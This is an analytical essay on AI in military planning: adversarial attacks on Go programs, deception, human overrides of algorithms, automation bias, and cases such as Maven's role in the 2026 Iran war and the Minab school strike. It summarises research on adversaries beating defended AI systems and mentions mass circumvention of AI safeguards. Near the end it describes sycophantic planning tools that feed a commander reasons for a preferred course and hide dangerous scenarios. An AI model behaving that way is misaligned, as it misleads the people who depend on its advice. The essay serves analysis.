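KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, and the original adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the new versions. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against that version at a deeper search setting. Search effort is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training an attacker against each defended program.

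| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Training on examples of the ring trick | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. Against the program with nine rounds of training, a new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to stop a known attack but hard to stop the next one. An army that repairs its planning tool after each deception could have the same problem.

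The attackers also had a copy of their opponent, which an enemy headquarters might not have. But an army that uses a commercial or downloadable model may be giving the enemy something very close to a copy. The problem extends beyond old Go programs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls training against attacks "a standard but flawed defense" for AI systems, and cites a competition in which entrants found more than 60,000 ways round the safeguards of 19 systems in public use. It adds that developers have greatly increased the effort such attacks take.

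### Are people harder to fool?

People would not fall for the ring trick, but they can learn to ignore a warning sign that is repeated often enough. In February 1942 German warships escaped from the French port of Brest after the Germans had jammed British radar at the same time every day. The operators had come to blame the interference on the atmosphere. Egypt mobilised its reservists 23 times before it attacked Israel in 1973, and by then Israel had stopped treating mobilisation as a warning.

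A machine that learns from past cases could make the same mistake. After 23 mobilisations without a war, a simple statistical rule with no prior information puts the chance of war next time at 1 in 25. The machine would do better only if its designers had programmed it to allow for an enemy creating a pattern on purpose.

Software and people therefore tend to fail in different ways, so a staff that checks its software's output is harder to deceive than people or software alone. The staff loses that advantage if it accepts the output without checking it.

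### Do more sensors put an end to deception?

The manual says that deception generally becomes harder as the enemy gains more sources to check, though some soldiers go further and think that satellites, cheap drones and software that combines their data have made it obsolete. For example, if each sensor independently has a 20% chance of exposing a decoy, the decoy has a 33% chance of surviving five sensors and an 11% chance of surviving ten. But sensors aren't independent if one trick can fool several of them, and a false story that reaches the enemy from many sources is more convincing.

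Modern War Institute's *Deceive or Die* argues that an army can hide its purpose even when it can't hide its presence. It cites the Kosovo war of 1999, in which Serbian forces built dummy aircraft and bridges from wood and canvas and used heaters and burning tyres to imitate the heat of real vehicles. According to the article, NATO wasted hundreds of precision weapons on these decoys. But that war took place long before current AI, and the article's modern example is an invented scenario in which a fake crippled destroyer tempts an American headquarters to break radio silence.

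Other writers see sensors as a reason for more deception. Small Wars Journal points out that camouflage nets tear and that dispersed units are easier to find because they must use their radios more. CSIS's *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups* calls for the US Army to revive the "ghost armies" of the Second World War, units whose main job was deception. These arguments for the need for deception don't show that the new decoys would fool the new software.

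Faster analysis by the enemy can help either side. Suppose the enemy takes five hours to analyse a report and decide, and four more to move its guns. If software cuts the analysis and decision to ten minutes, the enemy will react sooner to a feint, but also to the real attack. Its guns will arrive about four hours after it recognises the crossing at the ford, instead of nine. A deception against such an enemy may have to start later and achieve its purpose faster.

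Sensors cannot detect a decision that the attacker has not yet made. A brigade could wait where it can reach either of two crossings in two hours, then choose one at random just before it moves. The enemy may see every vehicle and still not know which crossing to guard. However, the brigade would have less time to rehearse and a longer approach.

Looking for deception everywhere can also lead an army to dismiss true information. Early in the Second World War, two German officers carrying secret plans for the invasion of Belgium and Holland made a forced landing in Belgium. The Belgians recovered the papers but took them for a trick, because such carelessness seemed impossible. Software that discards suspicious reports could reject genuine ones in the same way.

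### Could the enemy run the same model?

An enemy running similar software might be able to forecast the plan without seeing any preparations. In the north-south game, if the forecast is right with probability a and the defender always guards the forecast site, a northern attack succeeds with probability 80 − 60a per cent and a southern one with probability 60 − 20a per cent. At a = 50%, both equal 50%, the same as if the defender tossed a coin. At a = 60%, they fall to 44% and 48%, so even a slightly informative forecast helps the defender. At a = 90%, they fall to 26% and 42%.

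This is a real worry because Kim and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Foster all found that different language models give much the same answers. But they tested the models on quizzes, metaphors and small games, which have far fewer possible answers than a brigade's plan. None of them measured how well one model predicts another's battle plan.

The Go experiments suggest that an enemy gains much more from an exact copy of the program it faces than from a similar one. The ring adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo but only 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Against those two, it still predicted its opponent's moves as if it were playing KataGo. However, people who understood the trick used it to beat several programs, so an enemy might find a general weakness by studying one model and exploit it in another.

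An enemy would also lack some of the inputs, such as the brigade's fuel, the condition of its battalions and the commander's intent. But it could guess them, and run the model hundreds of times with different guesses. If 70% of those runs produced a plan that used the ford, the enemy would have good reason to guard it. The attacker could first test how predictable its plan is by giving its own staff the same public information and a similar model, and asking them to predict the plan.

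Variation between a language model's answers offers little protection. If a model chooses to attack in the north 70% of the time, when it should do so 25% of the time, its attacks have only a 32% chance of success against a defender who knows this and guards the north.

### Confused allies and frightened enemies

It is hard to keep the enemy uncertain without also confusing friendly forces. A neighbouring brigade that sees the feint at the bridge may move its artillery to support a main attack that isn't coming. Telling more people about the plan prevents such mistakes but makes a leak more likely. If each person who knows has an independent 0.1% chance of giving the secret away, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 100 people and 63% with 1,000.

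Deception can also damage trust outside the army. Military Strategy Magazine cites Israel's alleged use of deception in its 2021 conflict with Hamas, which reportedly involved the news media, as a cautionary example. Journalists who believe an army has used them to mislead an enemy have reason to doubt its next statement, even if it is true. American policy requires further legal review before planners deliberately deceive anyone outside the enemy's military decision-making.

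Deception is most dangerous when the enemy believes the threat and overreacts. Suppose a rival state fears a surprise attack. If it waits, it loses nothing if no attack comes and 100 points if one does. If it strikes first, it loses 60 points either way. It should strike only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 60%. A deception that raises its estimate from 30% to 65% could start a war that neither side wanted, even if the deception was meant only to tie down the rival's reserves.

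A rival that assumes the worst is more dangerous still. Under maximin, if it could lose 100 by waiting and would lose 60 by striking, it strikes even if it thinks the chance of an attack is 1%. Confusing it about one's intentions can't make it more cautious. It will hold back only if it can rule out an attack, or if it would lose more by striking first than it could by waiting.

Automation would leave less time to correct a mistake. White compares this danger to the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs wiped roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. If two nuclear powers both used predict-act systems, a faulty sensor or a planted signal could make one system act and the other respond before any leader knew that a crisis had begun. White wants commanders to require near-certainty before such systems act in a crisis, and to have them default to a defensive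 posture or stand by when the situation is uncertain. Two sides could adopt these limits without trusting each other's motives, but each would have to show the other enough to convince it that the limits were real.

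## Do people decide better when they overrule an algorithm?

A commander may reject a computed plan because the tool has the wrong objective, lacks an important fact or relies on deceptive information. Each is a good reason if true, but the commander may be mistaken. Nobody has measured how often commanders make this mistake in war. Researchers have studied the same problem in hospitals, companies and courts, where people may ignore an algorithm's advice.

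### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book that compared two ways of predicting what a person will do. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks about the evidence and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, a formula combines the evidence in a fixed way. About 20 studies had compared the two at the time, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*).

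Some of the formulas were very crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted which of 3,000 Illinois prisoners would succeed on parole by counting how many of 21 favourable factors each had. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this method at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

Grove later led a meta-analysis, which combined the results of 136 studies of predictions about health or human behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 64 of them, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. "Clearly better" meant roughly 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more. Their training and experience made little difference, and Grove and Meehl could find nothing in common among the 8 studies in which the experts did better.

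Expert judgement is still useful as an input to a formula. In 1941 the psychologist Phyllis Wittman predicted how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy by adding up 30 ratings, many of them psychiatrists' own impressions. Across 343 patients, her scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%. The staff could observe what mattered but were bad at combining their observations into a prediction. This is another reason for a military staff to enter its suspicion that a battalion is tired into the planning tool.

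### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the standard justification for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data.

The example is convincing because the fact is certain, its effect is overwhelming and the formula doesn't include it. If the enemy blew up a bridge an hour ago and the tool's top-ranked plan still depends on it, the destroyed bridge is equivalent to the broken leg. A battalion that looks tired is a weaker reason to overrule the tool, because the commander may be wrong about its condition and a tired battalion can still cross a river.

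People who look for broken legs, the rare facts that make a tool's plan a bad one, tend to find too many. Every attack has something unusual about it, so a commander who wants to make an exception can always find a reason. Suppose that 2 decisions in 100 involve a real broken leg, and that departing from the tool's plan raises the chance of success from 5% to 60% in those cases but lowers it from 70% to 55% in the other 98. A commander who spots both real cases gains 1.1 successes on average. But if the same commander also sees a broken leg in 10% of the other cases, those departures lose about 1.5 successes, and always following the tool would have been better. With these numbers, the departures help only if the false alarm rate is below about 7.5%.

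If 10 decisions in 100 involved a real broken leg, the commander could have a false alarm rate of 10% and still do much better than by always following the algorithm. The case for overruling the algorithm therefore depends on both how common such facts are and how well the commander recognises them.

### Hiring managers who made exceptions

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies filling the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

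The median worker stayed only 99 days, so the companies wanted people who would stay longer. Among workers who had already left, greens had stayed 12 days longer on average than yellows, who had stayed 18 days longer than reds. In an early draft, Hoffman and colleagues estimated that introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 15%.

They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant and passed over a green one, or hired a red applicant and passed over anyone with a better rating. Their data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires made after testing began. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even when compared with managers who had similar applicants to choose from. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more should have ended up with better workers. The managers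 did not seem to be trading length of service for productivity, because exceptions were not associated with higher output at the companies that recorded output per hour.

The data leave out job offers, which is an important gap because a manager who offered a job to a green applicant, was turned down and then hired a yellow one appears to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues tried to allow for this but could not rule it out. The study also compares managers' averages, so some individual decisions to overrule the test may have been very good.

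### Bail judges who did worse than a coin

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges, who decide whether defendants go free before trial, in one American city. The law told judges to release most defendants while keeping misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again) low. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The 62 judges overruled it in 18% of 37,855 cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

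A judge who jails more people will see less misconduct, even with no skill at telling who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the judge had instead released the 83% the algorithm rated as lowest risk.

But the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody can observe what those people would have done. To address this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. They measured how misconduct changed from stricter judges to more lenient ones and extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who released everyone.

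The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better choosing their overrides at random.

### What set the better judges apart

The better judges were no more experienced than the others, and they had similar politics and backgrounds, except that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overruled the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who were similar on the factors in its formula. But they used information that the formula left out differently.

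In a survey, the better judges said they paid attention to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also put too much weight on details that predicted little, such as an address in another state, and too little on the warnings in the case report that predicted misconduct.

Vivid events affected the weaker judges more. After they heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while free before trial, their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points within two work periods, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), even though the case had almost no bearing on the next defendant. The better judges' rate barely moved. A commander who has just lost a company at a ford may likewise be too reluctant to use the next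 ford.

Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The private information that gave the better judges their advantage therefore came mostly from paper rather than from seeing defendants in person, and the algorithm could have included much of it.

Letting only the best 10% of judges overrule the algorithm would require identifying them, which the researchers could not do reliably. Each judge had about 610 cases on average, which was enough to estimate the share of good judges but not to grade most judges individually.

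People also accept or reject advice for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Albright finds in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a lenient recommendation made judges 30 to 40% more likely to be lenient in close cases, apparently because it changed the personal risk of the decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

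### People and AI together

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Many armies hope that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone.

People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task to begin with, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI alone, as it did with most of the bail judges. One explanation is that people who are worse than the AI at a task are usually also worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

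The type of task mattered too. Combinations tended to underperform when people chose among given options, and did better when they created something, such as a text or an image. If that carries over to planning, officers would add more by helping to invent courses of action than by picking one from a finished list. However, the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since become much stronger, so adding a person probably now makes results worse on more tasks.

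### When intuition deserves trust

Some experts have reliable intuitions. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders who could look at a burning building and know what to do, often without comparing options. Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career on errors of judgement, was more sceptical. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he watched officer candidates perform group exercises and felt sure he could tell who would make a good leader. Reports from the officers' school showed that his forecasts were almost useless, yet he felt just as sure about the next group.

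In a joint 2009 paper, Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt and clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

Command is a collection of different tasks, and only some of them meet the conditions:

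| Task | Regular environment | Prompt and clear feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting artillery fire | Yes | Yes, from each shell |
| Estimating how long one's own brigade takes to cross a river | Mostly | Yes, in every exercise |
| Judging how close a familiar battalion is to breaking | Partly | Some, mostly in combat |
| Predicting what an enemy commander intends | Weakly, since the enemy may change on purpose | Often late and unclear |
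| Designing a campaign | Weakly | Perhaps years later |

A colonel's doubts about a tool's march times deserve serious consideration because the colonel has seen the brigade move many times. An equally strong feeling that the enemy will withdraw deserves less weight. Writers who credit commanders with *coup d'oeil* rarely distinguish between these kinds of judgement.

Even prompt feedback can mislead. Pfaff (2026) points out in *From Reliability to Fit* that a successful plan may have rested on bad reasoning. If a sound plan works 60% of the time and a poor one 40%, a commander who tries each once has a 16% chance of seeing the poor plan succeed and the sound one fail, and may wrongly conclude that the poor plan is better.

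Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, concludes that armies should consider more than whether a tool is reliable. An officer can check whether software has correctly identified a tank, but nobody can check a forecast of enemy intent in advance. Pfaff would judge the staff and its software as one system, by how well it detects and corrects errors in its picture of the war. This is sensible advice for a headquarters, but a commander can't use it to decide whether to accept a particular plan.

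### Cadets and wrong advice

Soldiers may accept bad advice from a tool (automation bias) or reject good advice (algorithm aversion). In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

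Horowitz and Kahn had earlier run an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw the opinion of an adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew most used it more carefully.

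Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time when the AI's advice was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the civilians.

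The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the civilians switched at about the same rate in both cases. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may have helped the cadets make this distinction, though they did not test this.

There are other possible explanations. In the practice rounds the civilians were right 52% of the time on a two-way choice, barely better than guessing, while the cadets were right 77% of the time, so the civilians had more reason to take advice. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but such adjustments are seldom perfect. The experiment also favoured stubborn people, because the AI's advice was wrong about half the time, and a cadet who never switched would have shown no automation bias.

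The study's figures for algorithm aversion are less useful, because Kahn and colleagues counted anyone who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice. By that measure, they report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 trials, about the number of easier rounds in which a cadet received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 44% ≈ 519), so the count seems to include many cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

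Identifying an aircraft in ten seconds is also very different from choosing a brigade's plan, and the cadets had not yet commanded anyone. Their results are encouraging about young officers with simple tools, but they are little evidence of how a tired colonel would judge a long, persuasive plan.

### Why a better tool can be harder to supervise

People check a tool less when it is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with tools that were always highly accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied. Pfaff draws on work by the philosopher John Zerilli and others, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable.

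Suppose 20% of one tool's plans contain a serious error, and the staff catches four in five of them. Then 4% of the plans go ahead with an error. A better tool makes such errors in only 5% of its plans, but the staff checks them less carefully and catches one in ten, so 4.5% go ahead with an error. The better tool still saves the staff much work, and if its error rate fell to 1%, it would be safer even with no checks. The danger is greatest when a tool is reliable enough that people stop checking it carefully but still makes too many errors to go unchecked. Time pressure increases this danger. In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military reportedly used Maven to put decisions before senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

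Relying on a tool may also weaken the skill people need to overrule it. The best evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards.

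That is a large drop within a few months. But the study compared different patients before and after, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen also depends more on constant attention than planning does. No comparable study has followed officers who plan with AI. An army could run one cheaply by taking staffs that use planning tools every day, having them plan one exercise in four without the tools, and comparing the results over several years.

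### From the courtroom to the battlefield

Soldiers often object that statistics about many cases don't apply to a single battle. Grove and Meehl answer a similar objection from doctors with the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette but can choose between two revolvers. One has one live round and five empty chambers, and the other has five live rounds and one empty chamber. The choice matters even though the prisoner will play only once.

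The answer applies to any decision in which someone knows the odds, but in war the commander often has to guess them. Grove and Meehl accept that it can be hard to decide which past cases to count. If attackers succeeded in 60% of all river crossings, 45% of those at night and two of the three against this enemy, each figure gives a different forecast, and the most relevant one is based on only three cases.

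The civilian studies differ from military planning most in the evidence behind their formulas. The hiring test and the bail score were based on thousands of real cases, and researchers could compare their predictions with what happened. No planning tool has a similar record for brigade attacks. The civilian studies show that people usually do worse than a formula that has proved accurate on the task, but not that they do worse than any software that produces a ranking. The evidence therefore applies best to forecasts for which armies have plenty of data, such as fuel use, breakdowns and march times.

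Commanders lack a record too. Showing that a commander's departures beat the computed plan 60% of the time, rather than 50%, would take about 194 departures by the usual statistical standards. If commanders departed from the plan as often as the bail judges did, 18% of the time, that would require more than 1,000 decisions. Even then, nobody sees how the rejected plan would have turned out, except in mock battles that try both plans. Without such a record, a general who believes he or she is in the best 10% is guessing, and Grove and Meehl would give that belief little weight.

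Broken-leg cases, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks, are probably more common in war than in a bail court. Bridges are destroyed overnight, units lose contact and orders change, often faster than anyone can update the software. This makes it easier to justify overruling the tool in some cases, especially when the reason is a definite fact that it has not yet received.

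But the enemy can also fake a "broken leg", the kind of exceptional fact that would justify overruling an algorithm. A defendant has little chance to study how a particular judge overrules the algorithm, whereas an enemy may know that a certain commander trusts scouts over software. The enemy could then arrange for the scouts to see mines being laid at an undefended ford, and the commander would reject a good plan because of evidence that seemed convincing.

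## What has happened where headquarters used AI for real plans?

Most of what the public knows about AI in working headquarters comes from officers who took part, officials defending their decisions and reporters' anonymous sources. Armed forces rarely publish what the software recommended.

### Three roles at US Forces Japan

Denzel recounts that planners at US Forces Japan used language models, which kept producing tidy schemes that each neglected one of the headquarters' duties. The planners advised the commander to accept three separate roles. They worked mostly on classified networks and also experimented with Ask Sage, which offers several companies' models.

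The failed schemes were still useful because they showed the planners where the commander had to make a choice. Generating a scheme took almost no effort, so the planners generated several and looked for where each one failed. A scheme built around military readiness, for instance, might treat diplomacy with Japan only as support for exercises.

The case only partly supports Denzel's conclusion that someone in authority must assert priorities, because the commander declined to rank the three roles. That choice also contrasts with Denzel's argument that campaigns succeed through deliberate imbalance. If an exercise and a diplomatic visit need the same officers in the same week, someone will still have to decide which takes priority.

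The case also doesn't show that people plan better than models, because the planners found no single scheme that worked either. Denzel blames the mission rather than the prompts or the data. A model might have suggested three roles if asked whether the headquarters needed one or several, but Denzel doesn't mention anyone asking.

Sookermany and Slensvik (2026), who teach operational art at Norway's staff college, give a reason to narrow Denzel's claim. In *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, they describe several traditions of operational art. In the Anglo-American tradition, analysts break the enemy's forces down into capabilities and weaknesses to discover the decisive point. In the German tradition, the commander sets the point of main effort by judgement as the situation develops. Denzel's claim fits the German tradition, but if all the enemy's fuel crosses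 one bridge, a staff that wants to stop the fuel can discover from data that the bridge matters most. Denzel's claim is stronger for priorities among ends, such as readiness and diplomacy, than among means.

Sookermany and Slensvik expect AI to strengthen the analytic tradition at the expense of the other tradition. In their teaching, student teams that used standard procedures quickly settled on similar courses of action, while teams that spent longer on the problem reached markedly different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve. This suggests that staffs can produce tidy, shallow plans by following a template, but Sookermany and Slensvik don't show that the slower teams' conclusions were better.

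### A brigade that devised its own plan

Three captains from the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade describe a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in an article for Modern War Institute. This was an exercise, but the staff had to produce complete orders under time pressure. It used AI for five tasks:

| Task | What the tools did | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the division's order | Listed tasks, limits and deadlines | Checked the list and sent out a warning order within an hour |
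| Mission analysis | Produced a structured draft | Judged the assumptions and risks |
| Drafting the order | Turned a 20-minute spoken briefing into a draft within another 30 minutes | Devised the plan and explained it aloud |
| Keeping documents consistent | Drafted timelines and synchronisation tables | Assessed the quality of the plan |
| Testing the plan | Generated awkward questions about its weak points | Discussed them in a staff meeting |

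The brigade wrote three orders in about 23 hours each. The captains call this much faster than most brigades manage, but they give no figures. Under the rule that a headquarters should take no more than a third of the available time, 23 hours is acceptable only if the attack is at least 69 hours away. The brigade at the river, with 24 hours available, would need to plan in 8 hours, almost three times as fast.

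The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer worked out the courses of action by hand at a map. The captains call this the most important finding of the rotation, but the staff had decided to work this way in advance. They never used a tool to generate a course of action, so they can't know whether the result would have been worse.

The officers did overrule the tools on details. They found wrong unit names, phase lines in reverse order, invented control measures (the named lines and points that coordinate movement) and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains credit the staff's discipline for catching these mistakes, but nobody knows how many the staff missed.

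A staff could estimate this by having two officers check the same order separately. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the second officer caught 60% of the errors the first one found. Fifteen is 60% of 25, so the order probably contains about 25 errors. Together the officers found 23, so they missed about two. The true number is likely higher, because an error that is hard for one officer to see is usually hard for the other too.

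### When Marine Corps students stopped asking

The Marine Corps staff college gave a small number of students a language-model tool in four of its five planning exercises in 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, examined surveys and the vendor's data to find out when the students used it. The students used it most during mission analysis, while they were still gathering ideas, and less when they developed and compared courses of action. Those who kept using it in the later steps rated its answers more highly, but they may have been the students who were best at using it.

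Students also used the tool more outside their own fields. An Army artillery officer was much keener on it when the exercise put him in charge of supply or information. In the final exercise the staffs were larger and many students worked in their own specialities. They felt little need for the tool and often found its output redundant, and many asked one another instead.

This is a reasonable way to save time, since an expert learns little from general advice. But it meant that students relied on the tool most where they were least able to notice its mistakes. Even a redundant answer can be useful, because if a tool reaches an expert's conclusion without having seen it, the agreement is modest evidence for that conclusion. The college did not judge the tool by the quality of the plans, so we can't tell whether the students who ignored it planned better. Models have improved greatly since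 then, and a specialist might now get more from them.

### What AI did in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping them hit ten times as many targets on the first day as would have been possible before the system existed.

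In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools sifted huge amounts of data in seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop notes that he did not name the tools. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped to choose weapons for them. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance.

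Defense One (2026) describes Claude as one part of Maven, correcting some early reports that gave it a larger role. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that language models scanned and summarised documents for the system. Palantir expected them to do more planning in future, including suggesting strategies.

There is therefore good evidence that software ranked targets and matched weapons to them, but no comparable public evidence that it ranked whole strategies for the war or compared attacking Iran with not attacking. The target list was a computed plan only in a narrow sense, because it listed what officers should strike once their leaders had decided to fight.

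It may be impossible to work out how often officers rejected the software's suggestions. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a military spokesperson says the US has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Earlier reports put the death toll as high as 175. President Trump blamed Iran, but ProPublica reports that he gave no evidence and that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school.

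The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that the US inquiry would probably blame old targeting data. Albergotti's unnamed sources say the compound was probably on a target list that the US had compiled over decades, and they also blame analysts for failing to notice the school. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have found the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

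In October a Bloomberg investigation, summarised by EconoTimes, reported a larger role for the software. According to people involved in the internal review, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand.

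These accounts are compatible. People left a wrong entry in a database, software turned it into a recommendation, and other people approved it. The US military made terrible targeting mistakes before it had Maven. Lawfare cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. Software may also help prevent such mistakes, for example by comparing each entry with recent images and public maps. After Minab, Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

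The official findings could settle how much Maven's recommendation mattered, but the Pentagon had not published them by 23 October. Egypt Independent reports that, according to lawmakers, the general in charge of the inquiry submitted a first version in April. In July, the lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

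If Bloomberg's sources are right, someone should have removed one of the recommended targets because of a definite fact, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Intuition would have been little help to an officer who saw only the old record.

Speed made such checks more important. Suppose one target record in 500 is dangerously wrong and reviewers catch half of these errors. A force should then expect 0.1 mistaken strikes if it strikes 100 targets and one if it strikes 1,000. To keep the expected number at 0.1 for 1,000 targets, reviewers would have to catch 95% of the errors.

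### Did software hide the danger in the Strait of Hormuz?

Within days of the first strikes, Iran brought shipping to a halt in the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. Srivatsan (2026), in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, claims that AI tools had ranked this scenario so low that it never reached the people making decisions. Srivatsan, a retired Indian Navy commander, attributes the failure to a loop with five stages:

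1. **Doctrine input:** Planners enter assumptions, such as that economic ties will restrain the enemy, and the system treats them as settled.
2. **AI training:** The system learns from historical data that reflect the same assumptions. From 2015 to 2024, Iran mostly fought through proxies and avoided direct economic strangulation.
3. **Filtered output:** The system can generate a scenario in which Iran closes the strait, but gives it a low confidence score, and the scenario ends up in an annex.
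4. **Reinforcement:** Busy commanders accept outputs that match doctrine, because only disagreement needs a justification. Each acceptance strengthens the original assumptions.
5. **Attention-gating failure:** The system ranks scenarios by confidence, relevance and fit with what the user wants, so the commander never sees the unlikely ones.

Srivatsan thinks sycophancy makes all this worse, because a sycophantic tool will give a commander who favours air strikes more reasons for them.

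A badly designed tool could behave this way. For example, it might give limited retaliation a 60% chance and a closure of the strait a 10% chance, then rank them by likelihood, with limited retaliation first. But if limited retaliation would cause 5 units of damage and a closure 100, the expected damage is 3 from retaliation and 10 from a closure, so ranking by expected damage would put the closure first. A briefing that showed only the most likely scenarios would leave out the closure, despite its higher expected damage.

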